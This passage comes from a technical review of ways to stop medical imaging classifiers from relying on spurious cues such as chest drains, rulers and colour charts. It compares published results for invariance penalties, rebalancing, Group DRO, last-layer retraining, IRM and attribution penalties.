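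A marginally invariant classifier may also depend on the cue more than an ordinary one. To reach the minimum error in the example, the network has to miss diseased patients only when the cue is present, which requires detecting the cue. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about race and sex, where an encoder may have to treat similar patients differently to make two groups look the same.

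Petersen and colleagues object to class-conditional invariance too. Unless the classifier is perfect, its scores generally cannot both satisfy this condition and be calibrated in both groups, meaning that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% risk in each. The condition also ignores differences in severity. If patients with a chest drain tend to have less trapped air, an encoder that makes diseased patients look alike with and without a drain has to remove some of that difference. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that meeting the condition also doesn't limit how far a prediction can change when only the cue changes.

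A developer can avoid the errors that marginal invariance would otherwise force by making the prevalence equal in both groups during training, which Petersen and colleagues describe as the obvious strategy. The lower bound on the errors is then zero, and a perfect classifier satisfies both conditions.

### Ten methods on three datasets

Müller and Berens compared these methods on three datasets in which the cue agreed with the label in 95% of training images. The first was the CheXpert data described earlier, with sex as the cue for pleural effusion. The second contained optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the retina, labelled for drusen, which are small deposits beneath the retina. The cue was an artificial filter that weakened a narrow band of spatial frequencies across the whole image, as acquisition noise might. The third, a simple check, contained handwritten digits labelled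 as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), with stroke thickness as the cue.

The encoder output only four numbers, two for the label and two for the cue, except in the adversarial method, where both heads used all four. The researchers also tested rebalancing, which oversampled the rare combinations of cue and label, both alone and combined with every other method. They trained each version five times on different splits. The table gives the average AUROCs on the balanced and inverted test sets.

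| Method | Digits, inverted | CheXpert, balanced | CheXpert, inverted | OCT, balanced | OCT, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
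| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The third test set was the original one from each collection. On CheXpert, each method's score on it matched its score on the balanced set to two decimal places. On OCT, none of the original test images had the filter, and every method scored 0.98 or 0.99, so a developer who tested only on those images would have had no reason to prefer any method to standard training.

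On inverted CheXpert images, the best results came from mutual information and from distance correlation with rebalancing, but rebalancing alone was only 0.01 behind. The standard deviations across the five runs were 0.03 to 0.05, so the three are effectively tied. The difference was a little clearer on OCT images, where rebalancing alone averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and adding distance correlation raised the average to 0.98 with almost no variation between runs.

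Müller and Berens also measured leakage, the information about the cue that remained in the part of the representation meant for the disease. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the cue from the 30 most similar representations. The table gives its percentage accuracy on the balanced test sets, where chance is 50%.

| Method | Digits | CheXpert | OCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80 | 85 | 84 |
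| Rebalancing | 84 | 67 | 80 |
| Adversarial | 59 | 69 | 76 |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 55 | 61 | 65 |
| Distance correlation | 64 | 76 | 77 |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| Mutual information | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 52 | 50 | 54 |
| MMD | 72 | 82 | 88 |
| MMD, rebalanced | 98 | 60 | 96 |

Rebalancing alone left much of the cue in the representation, even though the classifiers did well on the inverted sets. In the most extreme case, MMD with rebalancing on digits, the cue was readable 98% of the time, yet the AUROC on the inverted set was 0.97. These networks encoded the cue but hardly used it. That may be good enough for a finished classifier, but a developer who later trains a new head on biased data could easily bring the shortcut back.

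Müller and Berens suggest that MMD did poorly because kernel-based measures are sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their version only makes $z_1$ and $z_2$ similarly distributed, which is possible even when both encode the cue.

The methods helped less when the correlation was weaker. On digits, no method did much better than standard training up to a correlation of 85%. On OCT, the gains began at around 90% to 93%, and at 98% the best methods gained 0.4 to 0.5 in AUROC on the inverted set. On CheXpert, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, but the performance of adversarial training without rebalancing fell above 90%.

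Mutual information was the slowest method. On CheXpert it took 52 minutes to converge, compared with 6 for standard training and 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing. On digits it took more than eight hours, while standard training took a minute.

All these results come from a very small representation, so they may not hold for ordinary encoders, which output hundreds or thousands of numbers. That many numbers leave far more room for a cue and make dependence harder to estimate. In the runs with distance correlation and rebalancing, the disease part even collapsed almost to a line, so the network was using only one of its two numbers.

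### Does the prevalence gap explain the gain from rebalancing?

Rebalancing raised the AUROC of distance correlation on inverted CheXpert images from 0.49 to 0.85. This may be because rebalancing removes a conflict between the marginal invariance penalty and the disease loss. At a correlation of 95%, the prevalence is 95% with the cue and 5% without it, so predictions independent of the cue would be wrong at least 45% of the time on the training data. Rebalancing removes this difference in prevalence. In the table of four representations, encoding only the sign would then give the lowest total for every positive $\lambda$.

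Müller and Berens did not test this interpretation, but the leakage figures fit it. With the distance penalty, sex could be read from the representation 76% of the time without rebalancing and 54% with it. If the penalty had outweighed the diagnosis objective without rebalancing, leakage would have been low and diagnosis poor. Instead, the penalty seems to have been outweighed, leaving a network much like the one from standard training.

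*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that bears more directly on the explanation. They trained networks to recognise pneumonia in CheXpert images in which 90% of the women and 10% of the men had it. They penalised the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the representations of men and women, with and without weighting the images to make sex and pneumonia unrelated in the training data. They also tried the class-conditional version of the penalty without weighting.

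| Training | AUROC, same correlation | AUROC, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Class-conditional penalty only | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The marginal penalty did better with weights than without on both test sets, as expected from Makar and colleagues' proof that the unweighted penalty biases the classifier. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of weighting, because the settings for the unweighted version were also chosen using unweighted data. The low score for standard training on familiar data is also odd, and it had a standard error of 0.063.

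Class-conditional invariance should not need the weights, but it did no better here than the unweighted marginal penalty. Makar and colleagues suspect that small batches are the cause. In the example of 1,000 images, a batch of 50 contains on average 2.5 misaligned images, or about one for each diagnosis. One image gives very little information about a distribution, so class-conditional invariance can be the hardest condition to estimate even though theory favors it.

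Two results suggest that the prevalence gap does not fully explain the jump from 0.49 to 0.85. Rebalancing without any penalty reached 0.84, so most of the jump probably came from rebalancing itself. The mutual information penalty reached 0.85 without rebalancing, although it is also meant to produce marginal independence and should have the same conflict.

*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024), the earlier benchmark that Müller and Berens built on, helps with the second puzzle. The methods ranked in a similar order on inverted CheXpert images, with AUROCs of 0.46 for standard training, 0.53 for distance correlation, 0.67 for adversarial training, 0.80 for rebalancing and 0.88 for mutual information. With the mutual information penalty, accuracy was 93.5% on held-out digits that had the same 95% correlation as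 the training data.

The penalty had not made the predictions marginally independent of stroke thickness, because independent predictions could have been at most 55% accurate on those images. The predictions must have agreed with stroke thickness in at least 88.5% of the images, because the correct answers agree with it in 95%. Yet on balanced images, where the label does not predict thickness, thickness could be predicted correctly from the disease part only 48.9% of the time.

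The penalty seems to have removed only the information about the cue that the diagnosis did not need. This is close to class-conditional invariance, and it is what one would expect from the table of four representations at a moderate $\lambda$, since dropping the cue harms diagnosis less than dropping the sign. It is unclear why the mutual information penalty had this effect while the distance correlation penalty barely changed the network. The distance correlation penalty may have been too weak, since it lowered the AUROC on familiar CheXpert images only from 0.985 to 0.983 in the 2024 benchmark.

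Model selection could also have contributed, because both studies kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Without rebalancing, the validation images had the same 95% correlation as the training images, so using the shortcut lowered the validation loss. Müller and colleagues rebalanced the data before dividing it into training and validation folds. If Müller and Berens did the same, versions of the rebalanced methods were also chosen using fairer validation data.

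### Penalty weights and more than one cue

Real datasets usually contain several cues, and each one adds a loss to balance. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extended the mutual information method to two cues at once. The networks classified adults as younger or older from a single slice of a brain MRI. In the training data, sex and source study each matched the age group 90% of the time. The representation had one part for age and one for each cue. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

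| Method | Same correlation | Inverted | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 96.3 | 27.2 | 70.2 |
| Rebalancing | 91.8 | 81.9 | 87.3 |
| Distance correlation | 96.2 | 41.7 | 73.4 |
| Mutual information, one cue at a time | 74.4 | 45.7 | 58.9 |
| Mutual information, both cues | 46.3 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| The same, with attention weights only | 94.2 | 33.2 | 69.0 |
| The same, with loss scaling only | 85.6 | 74.2 | 79.8 |
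| The same, with both | 84.2 | 82.8 | 82.6 |

Penalising one cue was not enough, presumably because the network could still use the other. Penalising both without further adjustments reduced accuracy to about chance on every test set, as in the example where $\lambda$ is so large that the encoder does best by encoding nothing. Loss scaling, with the penalty's weight still at 1.5, reversed most of this drop. It gives more weight to whichever prediction currently has an above-average loss, usually age, which is harder to learn than sex or study.

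The version with only attention weights (learned weights on the cue parts of the representation) failed differently. Without loss scaling, the cue parts nearly stopped encoding the cues, and the accuracy of predicting the study from them on balanced images fell from almost 100% to 57.3%. A part that encodes nothing is independent of every other part, so the penalty could be small even when the age part contained a lot of information about the cues. A developer who splits a representation should therefore check that the cue part still predicts the cue.

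On chest X-rays, with sex and age as cues for pleural effusion, the full method and rebalancing scored almost the same on inverted images (70.4% and 70.3%), while distance correlation scored 42.2%. Fay and colleagues prefer their method partly because rebalancing the MRI data enlarged the training set by 224%. However, Müller and Berens found that rebalancing usually made training converge faster.

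Makar and colleagues choose the penalty's weight in two steps to avoid favoring classifiers that rely on the shortcut. They first discard every setting for which the MMD on held-out images differs significantly from zero, then pick the most accurate of the rest. Both steps use the weighted data. In their tests on bird photographs, this method produced a more robust classifier than choosing by accuracy alone.

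### Unlearning rulers and ink on skin images

In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) tried to make melanoma classifiers ignore surgical ink and rulers. They did not crop or mask the skin around the lesion, because doing so might remove useful evidence.

They compared three versions of the second head. The first used gradient reversal with an extra term that penalises confident predictions of the cue. The second replaced reversal with a confusion loss, which is lowest when the cue head gives every answer the same probability. The confusion loss avoids a weakness of plain reversal, which also rewards an encoder for making the cue head confidently wrong. A head that is always wrong still reveals the cue. The third version combined the confusion loss with gradient reversal.

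To create a strong bias, they removed all benign training images with ink and duplicated the malignant ones with ink 20 times, and did much the same for rulers. The test set had 130 lesions, each photographed with and without ink. They made the ruler test images by adding digital rulers to the plain photographs. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six runs.

| Method | Ink: plain | Ink: marked | Rulers: plain | Rulers: with ruler |
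|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Confusion loss | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Both | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Every version reduced the harm, but none eliminated it. The test is strong because each lesion appears both with and without the cue. But all the lesions in a marked set had the cue, so raising all their scores equally would not change the AUROC, and the drop in AUROC may understate how much the cue changed the scores.

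Of the three methods, gradient reversal worked best for ink and worst for rulers. A grid search gave very small weights, 0.03 for the confusion loss and 0.01 for gradient reversal's extra term, which suggests that a weight from one study is a poor guide for another.

The same paper also tried to remove the camera's signature, using image size as a stand-in for which camera took the image. Across five kinds of network and five test sets, the confusion loss beat standard training in 18 of 25 comparisons, and gradient reversal did so in 10. The confusion loss lowered the AUROC on all five test sets with ResNet-101, but with ResNeXt-101 it raised the AUROC on clinical photographs from a Korean hospital from 0.768 to 0.857. The AUROCs in two of the paper's tables differ by up to 0.028 for what appears to be the same gradient-reversal set-up, so the smaller gains and losses may be noise.

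Adding more heads did not help much. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei normally trained the confusion-loss head with a learning rate ten times higher than the rest of the network, but with several heads this made training unstable, so they stopped doing it. A single head for the instrument generalised better overall than any pair of heads they tried. Another group had earlier tried to unlearn seven artefacts at once and concluded that the method was not ready. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suggest that some of the seven heads may have interfered with the others.

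## Reweighting images and training across hospitals

In Müller and Berens's experiment on chest X-rays, rebalancing the training images did about as well as the best penalty on the representation. Rebalancing and related methods change how much each image's error counts, so that a network can no longer get a low loss by relying on the cue, but they don't constrain what the encoder represents.

### Filling the cue-by-label table equally

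A cue and a diagnosis divide the training images into four cells: diseased with the cue, diseased without it, healthy with it and healthy without it. In standard training, a cell's influence is proportional to its size. Resampling draws images so that every cell comes up equally often. With $k$ cells and $n_g$ images in cell $g$, the network minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(h(f(x_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

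The developer needs a cue label for every training image.

In the example of 1,000 images, each aligned cell has 475 images and each misaligned cell has 25, so a misaligned image now counts 19 times as much as an aligned one. The cue no longer predicts the diagnosis, and using the real sign alone gives the lowest average loss.

Resampling borders on preprocessing, but it leaves the spurious cue in the image, so it works only if the network learns to ignore that cue.

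The extra weight on the 50 misaligned images reduces precision, so a weighted average over all 1,000 images is only about as precise as an unweighted average over 190. Repetition is also a problem. In every 1,000 draws, each misaligned image comes up ten times on average, so after 20 such rounds the network has seen each one about 200 times.

A large network can follow the cue in general and memorise the 50 misaligned images as exceptions, which brings the training loss close to zero in all four cells. Reweighting the images then cannot improve the network any further, and it still fails on new misaligned images. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that very large models are especially prone to this. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that a handful of images covers little of the variety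 within a cell, and that each further cue makes the cells smaller. If a second, independent cue also agreed with the label 95% of the time, only two or three of the 1,000 images would be misaligned on both cues.

### Letting the errors set the weights

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the network whose worst group has the lowest average loss:

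$$\min_{f,h}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(h(f(x_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

In practice, every group starts with the same weight $w_g$. After each batch, the weights change according to the groups' current losses $\ell_g$,

$$w_g\leftarrow\frac{w_g\,e^{\eta\ell_g}}{\sum_{g'}w_{g'}\,e^{\eta\ell_{g'}}},$$

and the network takes a step to reduce $\sum_g w_g\ell_g$. If the groups are the four cells, Group DRO needs the same cue labels as resampling and starts from the same weights.

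In the worked example, a classifier that uses both the sign and the cue has an average loss of 0.05 on aligned images and 1.95 on misaligned ones. With $\eta=0.01$, 100 updates at those losses would raise the combined weight of the two misaligned cells from 50% to 87%. A classifier that uses only the sign has a loss of 0.42 in every cell, the lowest worst-cell loss possible here.

The group with the highest loss is not always a misaligned one, though. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023) reports an experiment with bandages as the cue, in which Group DRO helped the misaligned group more than equal weighting did but gave extra weight to the two groups without bandages. The rare group's loss had dropped early in training, so Group DRO shifted weight to the others. Memorisation could also cause such an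 early drop, in which case Group DRO would shift weight away before the network had learned anything general.

Just Train Twice is for developers without cue labels. They train a network in the standard way for a short time, collect the set $E$ of training images that it gets wrong, and train a second network to minimise

$$\sum_{i\notin E}\ell\big(h(f(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+c\sum_{i\in E}\ell\big(h(f(x_i)),\,y_i\big),$$

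with $c$ greater than 1. In the worked example, the first network's yes-or-no answers are wrong on exactly the 50 misaligned images, so $c=19$ would balance the data without a single cue label. Real error sets also contain mislabelled and difficult images. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and leaves no errors to upweight. As Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, point out, developers still need some cue labels for choosing between models.

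### Refitting only the head

Last-layer retraining (also known as deep feature reweighting) keeps the encoder $\hat f$ from standard training and fits a new head on a small set with equal numbers from every cell:

$$\min_{h}\;\sum_{i\in\text{balanced set}}\ell\big(h(\hat f(x_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

Only the balanced set needs cue labels. A head also has far fewer weights than a full network, so it is less able to memorise. The method depends on the encoder having learned the signs of disease along with the cue.

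Kina and Petersen tested refitting the head on pneumothorax classifiers that had learned to rely on chest drains. They measured performance as the harmonic mean of two AUROCs, one on aligned and one on misaligned images. Refitting the head raised this mean from 0.37 to 0.56, so the encoder's features still contained some evidence of pneumothorax. Recalibrating the classifiers' scores separately for patients with and without drains did better.

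### When a cell is empty

Reweighting changes how much each image's error counts, so it cannot help a group that has no images. No malignant image in the ISIC archive contains a colour chart, so for malignant lesions beside a chart $n_g$ is zero and the resampling formula divides by zero. Other methods can fail without warning. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Group DRO that assigns zero loss to any group missing from a batch, so a group with no images at all would lose weight at every step. Just Train Twice would find no errors in that group, and last-layer retraining would have no images for that quarter of its balanced set.

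The data also can't show how a classifier should label a malignant lesion beside a chart. Suppose one rule calls a lesion malignant whenever it looks malignant, and a second rule does so only when it looks malignant and there is no chart in the image. The rules disagree only about malignant-looking lesions beside a chart, and every such lesion in the archive is benign. The second rule therefore does at least as well as the first, however the images are weighted.

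A dermatologist would reject the second rule because a chart can't make a lesion benign. The developer has to supply that knowledge from outside the dataset, by editing the images or collecting new ones. Dropping every benign image with a chart would remove the correlation but leave the classifier unfamiliar with charts, which is probably the weakness of the classifier that Nauta and colleagues retrained.

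Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, found another source of outside information in an encoder trained to recognise a different disease. They studied heart failure in patients with acute respiratory failure. As an extreme case, they selected training images in which an attribute, such as being 63 or older, matched the heart failure label perfectly, which left two of the four combinations of attribute and label empty. In the test set of 111, the attributes and heart failure were unrelated.

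Their remedy began with an encoder pretrained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They trained it further to recognise pneumonia in their own patients, using data in which pneumonia was not correlated with the attribute. Then they froze the encoder and fitted only the last layer on the skewed heart failure data. Ordinary last-layer retraining does the reverse, training the encoder on skewed data and the last layer on balanced data. The table gives AUROCs for heart failure.

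| Attribute matching the label | Standard training | Pretrained on X-rays, all layers refitted | Encoder from pneumonia, last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The gains over standard training are large, though the small test set leaves wide margins of error (0.73 to 0.92 for age). But the cue still affected the repaired classifier's scores. In the experiment on sex, they separated women from men with an AUROC of 0.84, better than they separated patients with and without heart failure.

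In a second experiment, Jabbour and colleagues varied how easy the cue was to see by blurring images slightly more in one class than in the other. The remedy reached 0.82 when the difference in blur was hard to detect, the same as training on data without the correlation, but only 0.69 when it was easy to detect. They also made pneumonia itself correlate with the blur. The remedy tolerated a weak correlation, but it lost most of its advantage over standard training when the correlation was strong and the blur was not hard to detect.

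### Choosing the right groups

Most developers have small cells rather than empty ones, and could define them by more than one attribute. Alloula and colleagues tested how much the choice of attribute matters when a model detects pleural effusion in CheXpert images and pacemakers are the spurious cue. The presence of a pacemaker matched the label in 95% of the training images for one sex and 80% for the other. Standard training gave an accuracy of 0.898 on images with the same correlations and 0.659 on a balanced test set.

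Accuracy on the familiar images differed by 0.116 between the sexes. A developer who noticed this might balance the data by sex, but within each sex the pacemaker would still predict effusion. Alloula and colleagues built the same problem into three other datasets, one each of digits, faces and online comments, and trained networks with many groupings. The table averages the results of resampling and Group DRO over all four datasets, with "cue" and "sex" standing for the corresponding attributes in each.

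| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-off sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |
| Sex | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Sex and diagnosis | 0.699 | 0.074 |
| Cue and diagnosis | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Cue, diagnosis and sex | 0.792 | 0.020 |

Balancing by sex did not narrow the gap between the sexes, but balancing by the cue and the diagnosis halved it. The cue labels did not have to be perfect. Performance started to decline when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but stayed above that of standard training.

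Imperfect cue labels can be produced with little hand labelling. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) labelled just ten images in each cell by hand. They passed these through a pretrained encoder and gave every other image the cue label whose examples it most resembled. By these labels, only 246 of 13,393 training X-rays with pneumothorax showed no medical device, and only 277 of 14,010 healthy ones showed one. They ran a similar experiment on ISIC images with rulers as the cue. The table shows the AUROC and the accuracy, in per cent, in the worst of the four cells.

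| Method | X-rays, worst cell | X-rays, AUROC | Skin, worst cell | Skin, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard head | 35.6 | 0.690 | 0.0 | 0.863 |
| Head with cells weighted equally | 71.0 | 0.888 | 58.6 | 0.835 |
| Just Train Twice | 57.3 | 0.787 | 51.0 | 0.872 |
| Last-layer retraining | 58.6 | 0.755 | 26.9 | 0.858 |
| SpurCon | 73.0 | 0.889 | 65.0 | 0.848 |

SpurCon trains a small extra network to make the representations of images with the same diagnosis more similar, most strongly when the images come from the same patient and differ in the cue. On X-rays, it did only slightly better than simple weighting. Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining used a different, less specialised encoder, so their lower scores may be due to the encoder rather than the methods.

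The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, which use the same frozen encoder. On X-rays, weighting doubled the worst cell's accuracy and greatly improved the AUROC, so the classifier ranked patients better. On skin images, the worst cell's accuracy rose but the AUROC fell slightly. Fewer than 2% of those lesions were malignant, and a classifier that calls nearly everything benign will score zero in a malignant cell whether or not it uses rulers. The rise in accuracy probably came mostly from weighting malignant images more heavily, which made the classifier more likely to call any lesion malignant.

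### One predictor for every hospital

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs to know which hospital each image came from, but not which images contain the cue. It relies on spurious correlations differing from one hospital to another. With $R^e$ for the average loss at hospital $e$, *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the condition that a single head must be optimal everywhere:

$$\min_{f,h}\sum_{e}R^e(h\circ f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\in\arg\min_{\bar h}R^e(\bar h\circ f)\;\text{ for every }e.$$

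Suppose a cue agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of images at one hospital and 75% at another. When the cue is present, the best head for the first hospital would add 2.94 to the log-odds of disease, and the best head for the second 1.10. No single head is optimal at both, so the encoder has to drop the cue. A sign that is correct 85% of the time at both hospitals can stay. But if the cue is equally predictive at every training hospital, as a chest drain might be if the hospitals treat patients similarly, IRM does not push the encoder to remove it.

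Differences in prevalence can cause the opposite problem, making IRM reject a real sign. In the archives used in the test described below, pneumonia was present in 7.4% of X-rays at one hospital and 2.5% at the other. If a sign is present in 85% of patients with the disease and absent in 85% of those without it, a patient who has the sign has a 31% chance of pneumonia at the first hospital and 12% at the second. The best head therefore differs between the hospitals even though the sign is equally reliable at both. Resampling to equalise the prevalence would remove this conflict.

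The condition is also hard to enforce exactly. Developers usually replace it with a penalty on the gradient of each hospital's loss with respect to the head, which is zero when the head is optimal. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that a network can bring this penalty close to zero and still behave like a network trained the standard way on inputs unlike its training images. Images from a new hospital may be such inputs.

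Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared standard training with seven alternatives, including IRM and Group DRO with hospitals as the groups. They trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and tested on PadChest. In one version, they selected images so that pneumonia was far more common in men than in women in both training archives, but equally common in both sexes in PadChest. The table gives AUROCs on PadChest. The CORAL method matches the average and spread of the representations across hospitals.

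| Training | Eight findings | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, skewed by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.862 | 0.718 | 0.640 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.648 |
| IRM | 0.857 | 0.711 | 0.605 |
| CORAL | 0.855 | 0.756 | 0.653 |
| Standard, trained on PadChest | 0.894 | 0.841 | 0.840 |

No method consistently beat standard training, and none came close to a network trained on PadChest itself. IRM had only two training hospitals to compare, which is very few. Group DRO grouped the skewed data by hospital, but pneumonia was more common in men at both, so giving either hospital more weight left the shortcut in place.

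Johnny and colleagues report better results for Group DRO on CT scans from four centres. Its average F1 score for COVID-19 diagnosis was 0.835, compared with 0.827 for the best alternative loss they tried. However, all four centres were in the training data, so the test does not show how well the method would work at a new centre.

In the procedure as the paper describes it, the penalty offered as the explanation for the gain cannot affect what the network learns. The penalty, of strength $\alpha$, is meant to keep the group weights from drifting too far apart, but $\alpha$ does not appear in the weight update and the penalty does not depend on the network. Unless the code differs, the scores of 0.817, 0.824 and 0.835 for three values of $\alpha$ differ only because of random variation between runs, which is larger than the gain.

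### Do the gains carry over?

Zhang and colleagues measured overall performance, but a remedy could make a classifier treat groups of patients more equally at a new hospital without raising its average score. Yang's five-hospital study tested this possibility. Its longer version, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists the five methods as resampling, Group DRO, two kinds of adversarial training and a general technique for improving robustness. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four demographic attributes and many settings.

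The main measure was the gap between demographic groups in the error most likely to delay treatment, which for a disease is the share of cases missed. Models trained in the standard way to detect an enlarged heart had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Methods such as Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap on held-out images from the training hospital while keeping a similar AUROC.

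Networks with a higher AUROC at the training hospital also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere. The fairness gap was much less predictable. The correlation between gaps at the training hospital and gaps elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. In the latter case, networks with the smallest gaps at the training hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

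One reason is that moving a model to a new hospital can change its error rate more for one group than for another. A standard network trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no abnormality wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Balancing the original data does not protect against a change that happens only at the new hospital.

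The published version, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, also compares ways to choose a network when only data from the training hospital are available. Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute, choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps on outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Gradient reversal had the smallest average outside gap of any method, ahead of resampling and Group DRO. The reported p-values are as low as $10^{-117}$, but they appear to come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap samples, which would greatly exaggerate the evidence from 42 related settings. Unlike drains and rulers, age, sex and race can affect the risk of disease, so the result may not apply to artefacts. Neither Alloula and colleagues nor Nadir and colleagues included an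 outside hospital in their artefact experiments.

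## Penalising the classifier for using irrelevant regions

Most of the training methods covered so far require the developer to know which images contain the cue. Attribution penalties instead require the location of the evidence of disease, or of the artefact, in each image. A mask provides this information, but here the developer uses it only during training. The classifier receives the whole image, and its loss rises when pixels in the wrong place contribute to the prediction. In the clinic, it takes the unedited image without a mask.

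### Giving each pixel a share of the prediction

An attribution method computes how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Heatmaps display these numbers, and an attribution penalty adds them to the training loss.

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which a class's score changes as a pixel gets brighter. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. It starts with the score at the last layer and works back to the pixels, splitting each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If inputs $a_j$ reach unit $k$ through weights $w_{jk}$ and add up to $z_k$, then input $j$ receives

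$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{w_{jk}a_j}{z_k+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}R_k,$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and reduces noise. Suppose a score of 5 is the sum of 2 from a unit that responds to the lung and 3 from a unit that responds to a printed marker. The two units receive relevances of about 2 and 3, which they pass back towards the pixels. Negative relevance means that a pixel lowered the score.

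With $A_p(x_i)$ for the attribution of pixel $p$ in image $x_i$, a typical loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(h(f(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_p(1-m_{ip})\,A_p(x_i)^2\Big].$$

The mask $m_{ip}$ is 1 in regions the classifier may use and 0 elsewhere. It can exclude everything outside an organ, or only an artefact. An early method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), uses input gradients for $A_p$. Reducing these gradients by gradient descent requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute and more than double the memory needed.

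### Penalising colour charts in skin images

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, avoid second gradients by using contextual decomposition. This method carries two totals through the network, $\beta$ for the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and $\gamma$ for everything else. At the last layer they add up to the class score, $g(x)=\beta(x)+\gamma(x)$. When the chosen pixels belong to an artefact, the penalty pushes $\beta$ towards zero. Both totals come from an ordinary forward pass, so the method needs little extra memory and the developer can freeze the early layers.

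They tested the penalty on 21,654 ISIC images, with the colour charts as the cue. Software detected the charts as patches whose colour differed from typical light skin, so it could also mark dark skin as a chart. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three runs.

| Training | Test images without charts | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Standard, chart images dropped | 0.88 | 0.93 |
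| RRR | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The gains are small but larger than the variation between runs. RRR did poorly partly because its memory use limited it to batches of 16 images and ruled out a wide search for settings.

Neither test set contained a malignant lesion beside a chart, so the scores do not show whether the penalty would prevent the missed cancers that remained after inpainting. In principle, the penalty suits this problem better than reweighting because it directly discourages the network from using charts.

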